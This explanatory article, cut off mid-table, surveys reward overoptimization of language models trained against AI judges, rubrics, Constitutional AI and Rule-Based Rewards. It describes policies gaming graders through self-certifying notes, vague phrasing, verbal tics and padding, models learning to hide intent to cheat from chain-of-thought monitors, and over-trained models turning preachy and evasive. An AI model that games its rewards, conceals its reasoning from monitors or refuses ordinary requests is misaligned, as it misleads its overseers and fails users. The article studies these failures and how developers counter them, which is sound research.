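# Reward overoptimization against AI judges and rubric graders

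## How an AI judge's score becomes a reward and what overoptimization means

Reward overoptimization happens when training keeps raising a model's score after the score has stopped tracking the quality it stands for. It arises where developers cannot measure quality directly and have to train on a substitute. A program can check a sum against the right answer or run code against tests, but no such check exists for a summary or medical advice. Developers used to rely on human raters for such tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that human feedback became a bottleneck as language models grew. Since 2022, developers have increasingly had a second language model grade the first model's output, and trained the first on those grades. Only experiments can show how far this training can go before the grades stop tracking quality, and much of the controlled evidence dates from 2026.

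The model in training is the *policy*, and the language model that grades it is the *training judge*. The judge's score is the *proxy reward*, which training pushes up whether or not the answers improve. To check for improvement, researchers have a stronger or independent model, the *reference judge*, grade the same answers, or they compare the answers with known solutions. The result of either check is the *reference score*. A reference judge can also be wrong. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the goal behind it.

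### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a patient's question about two medicines. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes several answers. They differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The judge reads the prompt and each answer and returns a score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, so a slightly different model answers the next batch of prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, used this loop on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 16 answers to each. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

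The algorithm in that study, and in many like it, was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which applies equally to every token in the answer. Training makes tokens from answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change these probabilities by a large amount in a single update.

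If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages (each score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation) are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give the same advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers barely differ. When an AI judge scores answers that are about equally good, a slightly higher score for one turn of phrase determines which answers training reinforces, and it reinforces them as strongly as if the answers differed widely in quality.

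A judge's score can be optimized without training the model. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but the distribution of answers the user sees does, and a larger n optimizes the score more strongly. Researchers like best-of-n because they can control the amount of optimization by changing n alone.

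To compare different amounts of optimization, researchers need to measure how far a model's answers have moved from where they started. They usually use the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized model, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is measured in nats. If every answer the optimized model gives is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as it was before, the divergence is one nat. For best-of-n, researchers have long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, whose divergence cannot exceed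 log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the judge sees, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close for long texts, where the same answer rarely appears twice among the n samples.

A *KL penalty* in the training objective helps limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, as measured by the same KL divergence. GRPO allows for this penalty, but many implementations set it to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

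### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a *learned reward model*. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a language model that outputs a single number learns to predict their choices. The model picks up its criteria from these choices rather than from written rules, so it learns both what the raters cared about and whatever correlated with it in the data.

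A model *prompted with principles* uses written instructions in place of human comparisons. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of principles to generate critiques and preference signals. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares two ways of getting a reward from the prompted model. In the first, the prompted model only labels which of two answers is better, and a separate reward model learns from these labels and scores the answers. In the second, the prompted model rates every answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating is the reward. The difference matters for overoptimization because in the first method the policy optimizes against a learned imitation of the judge rather than the judge itself.

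A *rubric* breaks the verdict into a list of weighted criteria, often written for a single prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues had stronger models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, and gave the criteria fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The invented rubric below uses those weights to grade answers to a patient who takes a common blood-pressure drug and asks whether ibuprofen is safe.

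| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can weaken the blood-pressure drug | 1.0 | met | met |
| Warns of the risk to the kidneys | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop the prescribed drug | 0.9 | met | met |

The weights add up to 2.9. Answer A earns 2.2, for a reward of 0.76, and answer B earns 2.6, for a reward of 0.90. Suppose answer A also contains the remark that ibuprofen "may affect other organs", and a lenient judge accepts this as the kidney warning. Answer A now scores 1.00 and beats answer B. GRPO will reinforce the vague remark along with the rest of the answer.

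Some rubrics list faults with negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns points equal to the size of a negative weight when the judge finds the fault absent. The points earned are divided by the sum of the sizes of all the weights, so the reward still lies between 0 and 1. Summing points this way remains common, though Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that grading a full rubric takes more judge requests as the number of criteria grows. Some developers save money by having the judge check all the criteria in one call.

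Another option is to show the judge the rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, this method beat a 1–10 rating without a rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that advantage may come from a closer fit to its grading tendencies. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, up to 7 percent, but it is easier to trust because that benchmark is a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

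### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind overoptimization comes from economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that this slogan combines. They often occur together, but they differ in how bad the results can get.

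In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure selects for both. If a judge's verdicts on borderline answers are partly luck, the highest-scoring answer out of a hundred is probably both good and lucky, and its true quality is lower than its score suggests. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of the extra score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises with the score, so a judge with only this fault would never make the answers worse. Randomness that changes with each verdict is mainly a problem for best-of-n, which keeps the lucky answer. Over many training updates this randomness averages out, and the policy picks up only the errors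 that repeat.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes answers into a range where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers of 100 to 400 words, longer ones may well be more thorough, and a judge that favours length will mostly be right. But training can push the policy to write 3,000-word answers, where the extra length is padding that the judge still rewards. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

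*Causal* Goodhart occurs when training optimizes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to cite studies, so citations and accuracy go together in human writing, and a judge that gives credit for citations works well on those texts. When training adds citations to a model's answers, the score rises but accuracy doesn't, because adding citations doesn't make an answer more accurate.

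In the *adversarial* variant, a second agent with its own goals deliberately acts on the measure. For example, a policy that knows a grader will read its answer might end with a note certifying that the answer satisfies every criterion. This is hard to distinguish from blind search, because ordinary training can also produce such a note by chance and reinforce it when it raises the score, without any planning by the policy. The note would then count as an extremal case.

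Optimizing a measure further can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the useless case weak and the harmful case strong, and proves that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible, favour the harmful case.

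### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of the rise and fall of true quality during optimization, using learned reward models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, served as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm on which GRPO builds, and tracked the gold model's score of the results.

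The gold score first rose and then fell, and two simple curves described it. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimization pays at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors eat the gain. The best-of-n curve passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve has a known flaw at the other end: its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the start.

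Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times the peak's distance and about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

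The constants in this example are invented, not fitted to any experiment. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.15, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 0.6 at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes n of about 147. At n = 60,000, a third of that gain is lost. At d = 4, or 16 nats, all of it is lost, but getting there takes about 24 million samples per prompt, so few people will ever reach it by sampling. Reinforcement learning needs its own constants. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the gain peaks at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and falls to zero at about 55 nats. Reinforcement learning can get that far without millions of samples per prompt, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and the distance keeps growing with the number of steps.

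In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, even if it works well within one of them. Larger proxies did better, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion, but surprisingly, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes. In their runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

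The curves also give evidence about the mechanism, because the gold score fell and simple regressional error cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of the b term, to extremal Goodhart, in which answers move outside the range covered by the proxy's training data. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, since their models were too weak for it, and they warned against extrapolating the curves to models capable of it.

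The study's appendix includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From a hundred samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a definition of a pothole, which it scored at 0.95 and the gold model at 0.55. Scores on a single question are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions. But the gold model scored the pothole definition above the sponge, so it is plainly a proxy too, and the study doesn't measure how far it is from what people want.

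### What changes when the judge is a prompted model

These curves describe learned reward models, and they may not carry over to a judge that works from a prompt. One difference is that a reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As the policy improves, its answers look less and less like those. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this drift, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calls it staleness. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers helps, and the formula of Gao and colleagues can be used to estimate how much. If the distance d is split into k equal stages with a new reward model for each, each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), for a total of d(a − b log d + b log k). That is b·d·log k more than a single reward model would give. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from stage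 to stage and that distances simply add up, and either assumption could be wrong.

A prompted judge is a general model trained on a wide range of text, with no training set of its own that could become outdated, so it may well be more robust at the start. The policy may still reach answers on which the judge errs, because the judge grades some kinds of text more reliably than others, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, and the judge usually stays fixed throughout training. A reward model can be repaired with fresh comparisons, but there is no routine equivalent for a judge with a lasting blind spot.

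A second difference is that people can read the criteria, which is probably more useful in practice. A developer who notices a vague criterion can rewrite it. Criteria also help the judge score more accurately. Gunjal and colleagues took approved answers to roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, made a deliberately altered version of each, and checked how often judges of various sizes gave the original the higher score. A rubric improved every judge's accuracy and helped the small ones most. However, none of those answers came from a policy being trained against the judge. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail on answers from such a policy, because thousands of updates have selected them for high scores.

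Rubric scores also differ in scale. Learned reward models have no natural zero or ceiling, and the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments kept growing roughly in line with d for as long as they optimized. A rubric score cannot exceed 1. Once every answer in a group has full marks, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds no further optimization pressure, so the fitted curves cannot apply unchanged. The ceiling also limits how far the judge can overrate any single answer, which should help if long-tailed errors are what makes Goodhart's law harmful. But an answer with full marks can still be arbitrarily bad, because the rubric does not penalize a confident falsehood that no criterion covers.

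The prompted judge is therefore still a proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. The bias term includes preferences for long answers, flattery and claims in an answer that it is good. In this model, reward hacking is optimization that increases the bias term instead of the true reward. The sum is a simplification, since biases can interact with quality, but it shows why a judge that is right on average at the start can mislead later. Training changes the answers, which changes the size of the bias. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise write that rubrics "remain proxy objectives". One of their policies, trained under a weak judge, reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and then declined.

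Nobody can observe the true reward, so studies of AI judges look for two score curves that diverge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a typical method. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers prompts unlike those it was trained on, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. Constant leniency in one judge would shift its curve but could not make the gap grow during training.

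## Constitutional AI and other rewards from a model prompted with principles

One early sign of overoptimization against AI feedback came from reading a model's answers rather than comparing two score curves. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples, and a language model labelled the answers for harmlessness. People labelled answers only for helpfulness.

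Training had two stages. In the first, a model that had been trained to be helpful but not to be harmless answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained another model to imitate the rewritten answers. That model was the starting policy for the second stage, reinforcement learning.

### From a principle to a reward

To produce the reward, the starting policy wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate *feedback model* received the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle for choosing between them. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The text ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to A and B and rescaled them to add up to one. If the model gave A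 a probability of 0.56 and B 0.14, the label was 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 labels in this way, one per prompt, and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a reward model, which they call a *preference model*, on this mixture, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave the policy's responses. They did not use the feedback model again during training, and the preference model never received the principles.

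The policy is therefore two steps away from the written principles. At the first step, the feedback model can misapply a principle. Bai and colleagues used 438 comparisons, most of them written to be difficult or to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to measure how well language models pick the better of two answers. From the trend across model sizes, they expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to match preference models trained on human labels. Their largest models had 52 billion, so their feedback model probably did not quite match those preference models.

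At the second step, the preference model can generalize wrongly from correct labels. If the better answers in its training data often end on a warm sentence, it may reward warm endings in general. It also had to generalize well beyond its labelled data, since reinforcement learning used about 674,000 provocative prompts and only 183,000 of them had a label. The same model wrote the labelled answers and served as the starting policy. Bai and colleagues expected this to help because the preference model would be scoring familiar text, at least early in training. They also warned that preference model scores become less reliable at high values, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward high scores. For future work, they suggested continuing to label fresh answers during training, which is easy to automate when a model does the labelling.

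### What the over-trained models wrote

With too much training, the models became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions. They also added stock phrases to most of their replies to provocative prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model clearly rejected the idea in its first sentence. It then assured the user that having such questions was normal, called the user "valued and worthy", and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more. Such replies aren't dangerous, and a single one might even seem kind, but they are useless as a response to nearly everything.

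Bai and colleagues described this as Goodharting and cited Gao and colleagues, but they did not trace the phrases to a cause. The principles are a plausible one. Five of the sixteen used for labelling call for an answer that is polite, friendly, cordial or similar. One first-stage instruction was to rewrite the answer as a caring friend or therapist would, so the starting policy had probably already learned to write comforting sentences. The labelling principles could then have led the feedback model to prefer answers that contained them.

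The labelling format also hid the repetition. A feedback model that compares two answers to one prompt cannot account for the same sentence appearing in thousands of other answers. The preference model has the same limitation because it scores one answer at a time. If a comforting sentence slightly improves each answer on its own, adding it to every answer raises the reward, with no penalty for the repetition.

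A measure of harmfulness would not have revealed the problem either, because a preachy answer that ends with a comforting line is still harmless. Bai and colleagues had a language model, trained on people's ratings, score the harmfulness of answers to 64 provocative prompts from 0 to 4. By this measure, the policies trained on AI feedback became steadily less harmful.

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, often replied to sensitive questions with a canned refusal. In crowdworker comparisons, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on those older judgments fell in the later part of training. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming more evasive because the old labels had rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers in the new tests had instructions to prefer an explanation over a refusal when both were equally harmless, so part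 of the fall reflects a change in what the researchers wanted. Still, training on a reward learned from human labels was moving the model away from what people now preferred.

### Four remedies

Bai and colleagues tried four changes that seemed to make the answers better and more varied. They judged this by reading outputs, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

The simplest fix was to rewrite the principles. Three of the sixteen steer the feedback model away from answers that sound preachy, accusatory, condescending or the like. Since the researchers drew a principle at random for each comparison, about 19 percent of the labels, or some 34,000, came from one of these three. Rewriting principles fixes only faults that someone has noticed and can describe.

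Bai and colleagues found that drawing a principle from a set of sixteen for each comparison made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. This is probably because an oddly worded principle then affects only about one label in sixteen. The method helps less when several principles favor the same trait, as the five that ask for politeness do. It also can't remove a bias that runs through all of the feedback model's comparisons, because every label still comes from that model.

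Bai and colleagues also used *soft labels*, which keep the feedback model's probability that each answer is the better one. A *hard label* gives 1 to the preferred answer and 0 to the other, so a near tie at 0.52 counts as much as a clear case at 0.95. Soft labels gave much better results, and they suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers favoured at about 60 percent were better about 60 percent of the time.

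The labeller's probabilities were no longer well calibrated when it reasoned before choosing. In one version of the method, the researchers asked a helpful assistant model to think step by step about the two answers and then pick one. Reasoning made the larger models more accurate, but the written reasoning usually stated a choice, and the model then gave that choice a probability close to 1. This probability mostly reflects what the reasoning concluded and is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is right.

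The remedy was *clamping*, which moves any probability outside a fixed range to the nearest end of the range. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Limits of 20 and 80 percent improved results slightly, and limits of 40 and 60 percent improved them further, so Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main results.

### How clamping weakens a confident error

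Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Answer A names them, while answer B refuses and lectures the user about poisoning people. The labeller reasons that B is more cautious and gives it a probability of 0.98, although most people would prefer A.

A preference model converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). For a label of p, the usual training loss is lowest when the gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)). The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is the label minus the model's current probability, which is 0.5 if the two answers start with equal scores.

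| | Before clamping | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Label for answer B | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Odds in favour of B | 49 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Score gap that fits the label | 3.89 | 0.41 |
| Pull on the gap at the start | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Suppose the data also contain similar pairs in which the labeller correctly prefers the informative answer with probability 0.60. Each of these labels pulls against the lecture with a strength of 0.10. It takes five of them to outweigh the unclamped error but only one to cancel the clamped error.

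After step-by-step reasoning, nearly all the labels are close to 0 or 1, so clamping pulls nearly all of them toward 0.5, whether they are correct or mistaken. If the labeller prefers lectures every time, the preference model will still learn to prefer lectures, but by a smaller margin. Clamping probably also shifted the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, since Bai and colleagues describe it only for the AI's harmlessness labels, not for the human helpfulness labels.

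With a fixed KL penalty, a smaller gap keeps the policy closer to its starting point. But GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so if clamping shrank every gap by the same factor, the division would cancel the effect. In GRPO, clamping would help mainly by letting other evidence outweigh confident errors, as in the example.

Averaging over several separate chains of reasoning would recover the labeller's uncertainty more directly. Bai and colleagues averaged five in their accuracy test and saw a small further improvement, but this requires running the labeller five times for each comparison.

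### A judge that reads the specification

OpenAI dropped the learned preference model from this part of its safety training for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that is given OpenAI's written safety specification and scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The judge is the only step between the written rules and the policy, so any error in its scores goes directly into the reward.

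The policy learns the specification before this stage. A model with the specification in its prompt writes reasoning and answers that refer to the rules. A judge with access to both the reasoning and the answer grades each example several times, and the lowest grade determines whether the example is kept, because any single reading may miss a problem. The researchers then remove the specification from the prompts and train the policy on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.

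The specification is much more detailed than Anthropic's sixteen principles. It defines which requests the model should answer, refuse or handle with special care, and it also sets rules for style. Because the whole text is long, the judge receives the detailed rules only for the type of request at hand, such as self-harm or illegal activity, and an outline of the rest. A flat refusal should contain only a short apology and a short statement that the model can't help, and should not advise the user to see a professional. In one of the Constitutional AI paper's sample answers, the model is asked whether Asians can be trusted. It condemns the question and then suggests therapy, which is very close to such advice. OpenAI's style rules would give a judge an explicit reason to mark that answer down.

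Some evidence suggests that this reward improved style. OpenAI used it for o1 and o3-mini but not for the earlier o1-preview. The share of flat refusals that followed the style rules rose from 0.69 for o1-preview to 0.79 for o1. Guan and colleagues hypothesize that the judge was responsible, but the two models may differ in other ways. Gains were much larger on sensitive topics, such as a rise from 0.01 to 0.92 for replies about self-harm, but these are weak evidence of the judge's effect because OpenAI had rewritten those guidelines between the two releases and o1-preview had trained on the old ones. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview, at 0.90 against 0.93.

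The check on harmful content also relied on an automated grader with access to OpenAI's policies. If that grader interprets the rules as the training judge does, it would share the judge's mistakes. The results on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, are more convincing because human reviewers checked them and agreed with the automated grades.

### Why the judge does not see the reasoning

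During reinforcement learning, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI hid the policy's chain of thought from the judge to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. If the judge could read the chain of thought, the policy could raise its score by writing reasoning that sounds compliant, even if that reasoning had nothing to do with the answer.

The reasoning is also useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves this out. In coding experiments, OpenAI found that a monitor that could see an agent's reasoning and actions was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. If a training judge punished statements of intent to cheat, the policy could learn to omit them and still cheat.

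Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes only the direct pressure on it. When an answer scores well, reinforcement learning usually makes everything the policy wrote to reach it more likely, including the chain of thought. Without the reasoning, the judge also can't detect that a harmless-looking answer came from a plan to exploit the grading. That limitation seems acceptable if a separate monitor reads the reasoning and its results aren't used in the reward.

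Keeping the two apart takes care in practice. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* for mistakenly letting training put pressure on its models' chains of thought (CoT) more than once. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring that reasoning, and that it does not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

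OpenAI made the practice a general recommendation in September 2026, in guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company wants to withhold step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. It also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. These recommendations partly conflict, because a grader given less information will miss more exploits, and those exploits can still earn a reward.

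Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists measures OpenAI had already been taking for its most capable models, including better reward models and training to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders. OpenAI evidently did not consider such exploitation a solved problem in 2026.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account of a reward producing a verbal habit in a released product. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. This did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

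ChatGPT then offered several personalities. One, called Nerdy, had instructions to be playful with language. It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Per response, these mentions were nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned these creatures with answers to the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company examined. This looks like causal Goodhart, because adding goblins to an answer does little to make it playful, even though playful writing sometimes contains them.

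The comparison leaves some doubt about whether the word itself raised the reward, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. Replacing only the word and rescoring the answer would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test. It also does not say whether the reward came from a prompted judge, a learned reward model or some other grader. The case is therefore good evidence that a reward for style can produce a verbal habit, but weaker evidence about prompted judges in particular.

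OpenAI rewarded the habit only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but during training the creatures also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. Answers from reinforcement learning can end up as examples for later supervised training, and a model that imitates them becomes more likely to write about goblins even where no reward favours it. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, and it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same kind.

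As with the comforting phrases in Constitutional AI, the fault was hard to see in a single answer. A single mention of a goblin can be charming, and no failing evaluation pointed to the problem. People saw it when they counted words across many conversations, which a grader that sees one answer at a time cannot do.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used those words even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt telling the model to limit its mentions of goblins.

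## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards and the grading of propositions

Constitutional AI's principles are broad, so the feedback model had to interpret what counted as harmful or polite. OpenAI wanted tighter control over how its models refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that answers only narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, and a formula that turns the answers into a reward. OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

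OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards partly because of problems with human raters. In one experiment, raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting a preference like this usually requires collecting new labels, and written rules avoid that.

### From a behaviour policy to a ranking

The method starts from a *behaviour policy*, a document that sets out how the model should respond to each kind of request. The policy used in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each request one of three response types. A *hard refusal* is a flat refusal with a short apology. A *soft refusal*, for users who talk about harming themselves, acknowledges their feelings and declines to give methods. For everything else, including harmless questions that sound dangerous,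 the model should *comply*.

Mu and colleagues split this document into 21 propositions, or yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains judgmental language", "contains disallowed content" and "encourages the user to seek professional help". Rules then rank combinations of these propositions for each response type. In a simplified three-class version for hard refusals, an apologetic refusal without judgment is ideal, a judgmental one is less good, and a reply that complies is unacceptable. The experiments used five classes. The same proposition can count for one type of reply and against another. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not.

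The training judge grades one proposition at a time. Its prompt describes the relevant policy and includes some worked examples, and it may answer only "yes" or "no". The grade is the probability it gives to "yes". The researchers chose a model trained only to be helpful as the judge, because it identified disallowed content more precisely. They tuned the prompts by hand on 518 replies they had labelled themselves.

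OpenAI also computed a probability for each class by multiplying the grades of the propositions that define it and rescaling the results to add up to one. Together, the grades and class probabilities give between 18 and 23 numbers per reply, depending on the response type.

### Fitting the weights

The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

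where each φ is one of those numbers and each w is its weight. R_help is the score of a learned reward model, trained on people's judgments of helpfulness alone. It has seen no requests for unsafe content, and on prompts that call for a hard refusal it does not separate good refusals from harmful replies.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues needed replies in a known order of quality. They had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 safety prompts, with instructions about which faults to include. For a hard refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one reply with the disallowed content. The rules supply the order, so nobody has to compare the replies. For each pair in which a should rank above b, the *hinge loss* is

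max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

and the fit minimises its average over all pairs. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, so nothing pushes the weights higher after that. OpenAI explains that it wants the rules strong enough to enforce the safety preferences without affecting the total more than necessary, which leaves the helpfulness model in charge of matters such as writing style. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

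### Three replies scored by hand

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car. Reply A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Reply B is "I'm sorry, but only a thief would ask that, and I can't help." Reply C explains how to force the lock. The numbers below are invented, and the grades are rounded to 0 or 1.

| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an apology | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
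| States that it can't help | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains judgmental language | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains disallowed content | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum from the rules | | 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
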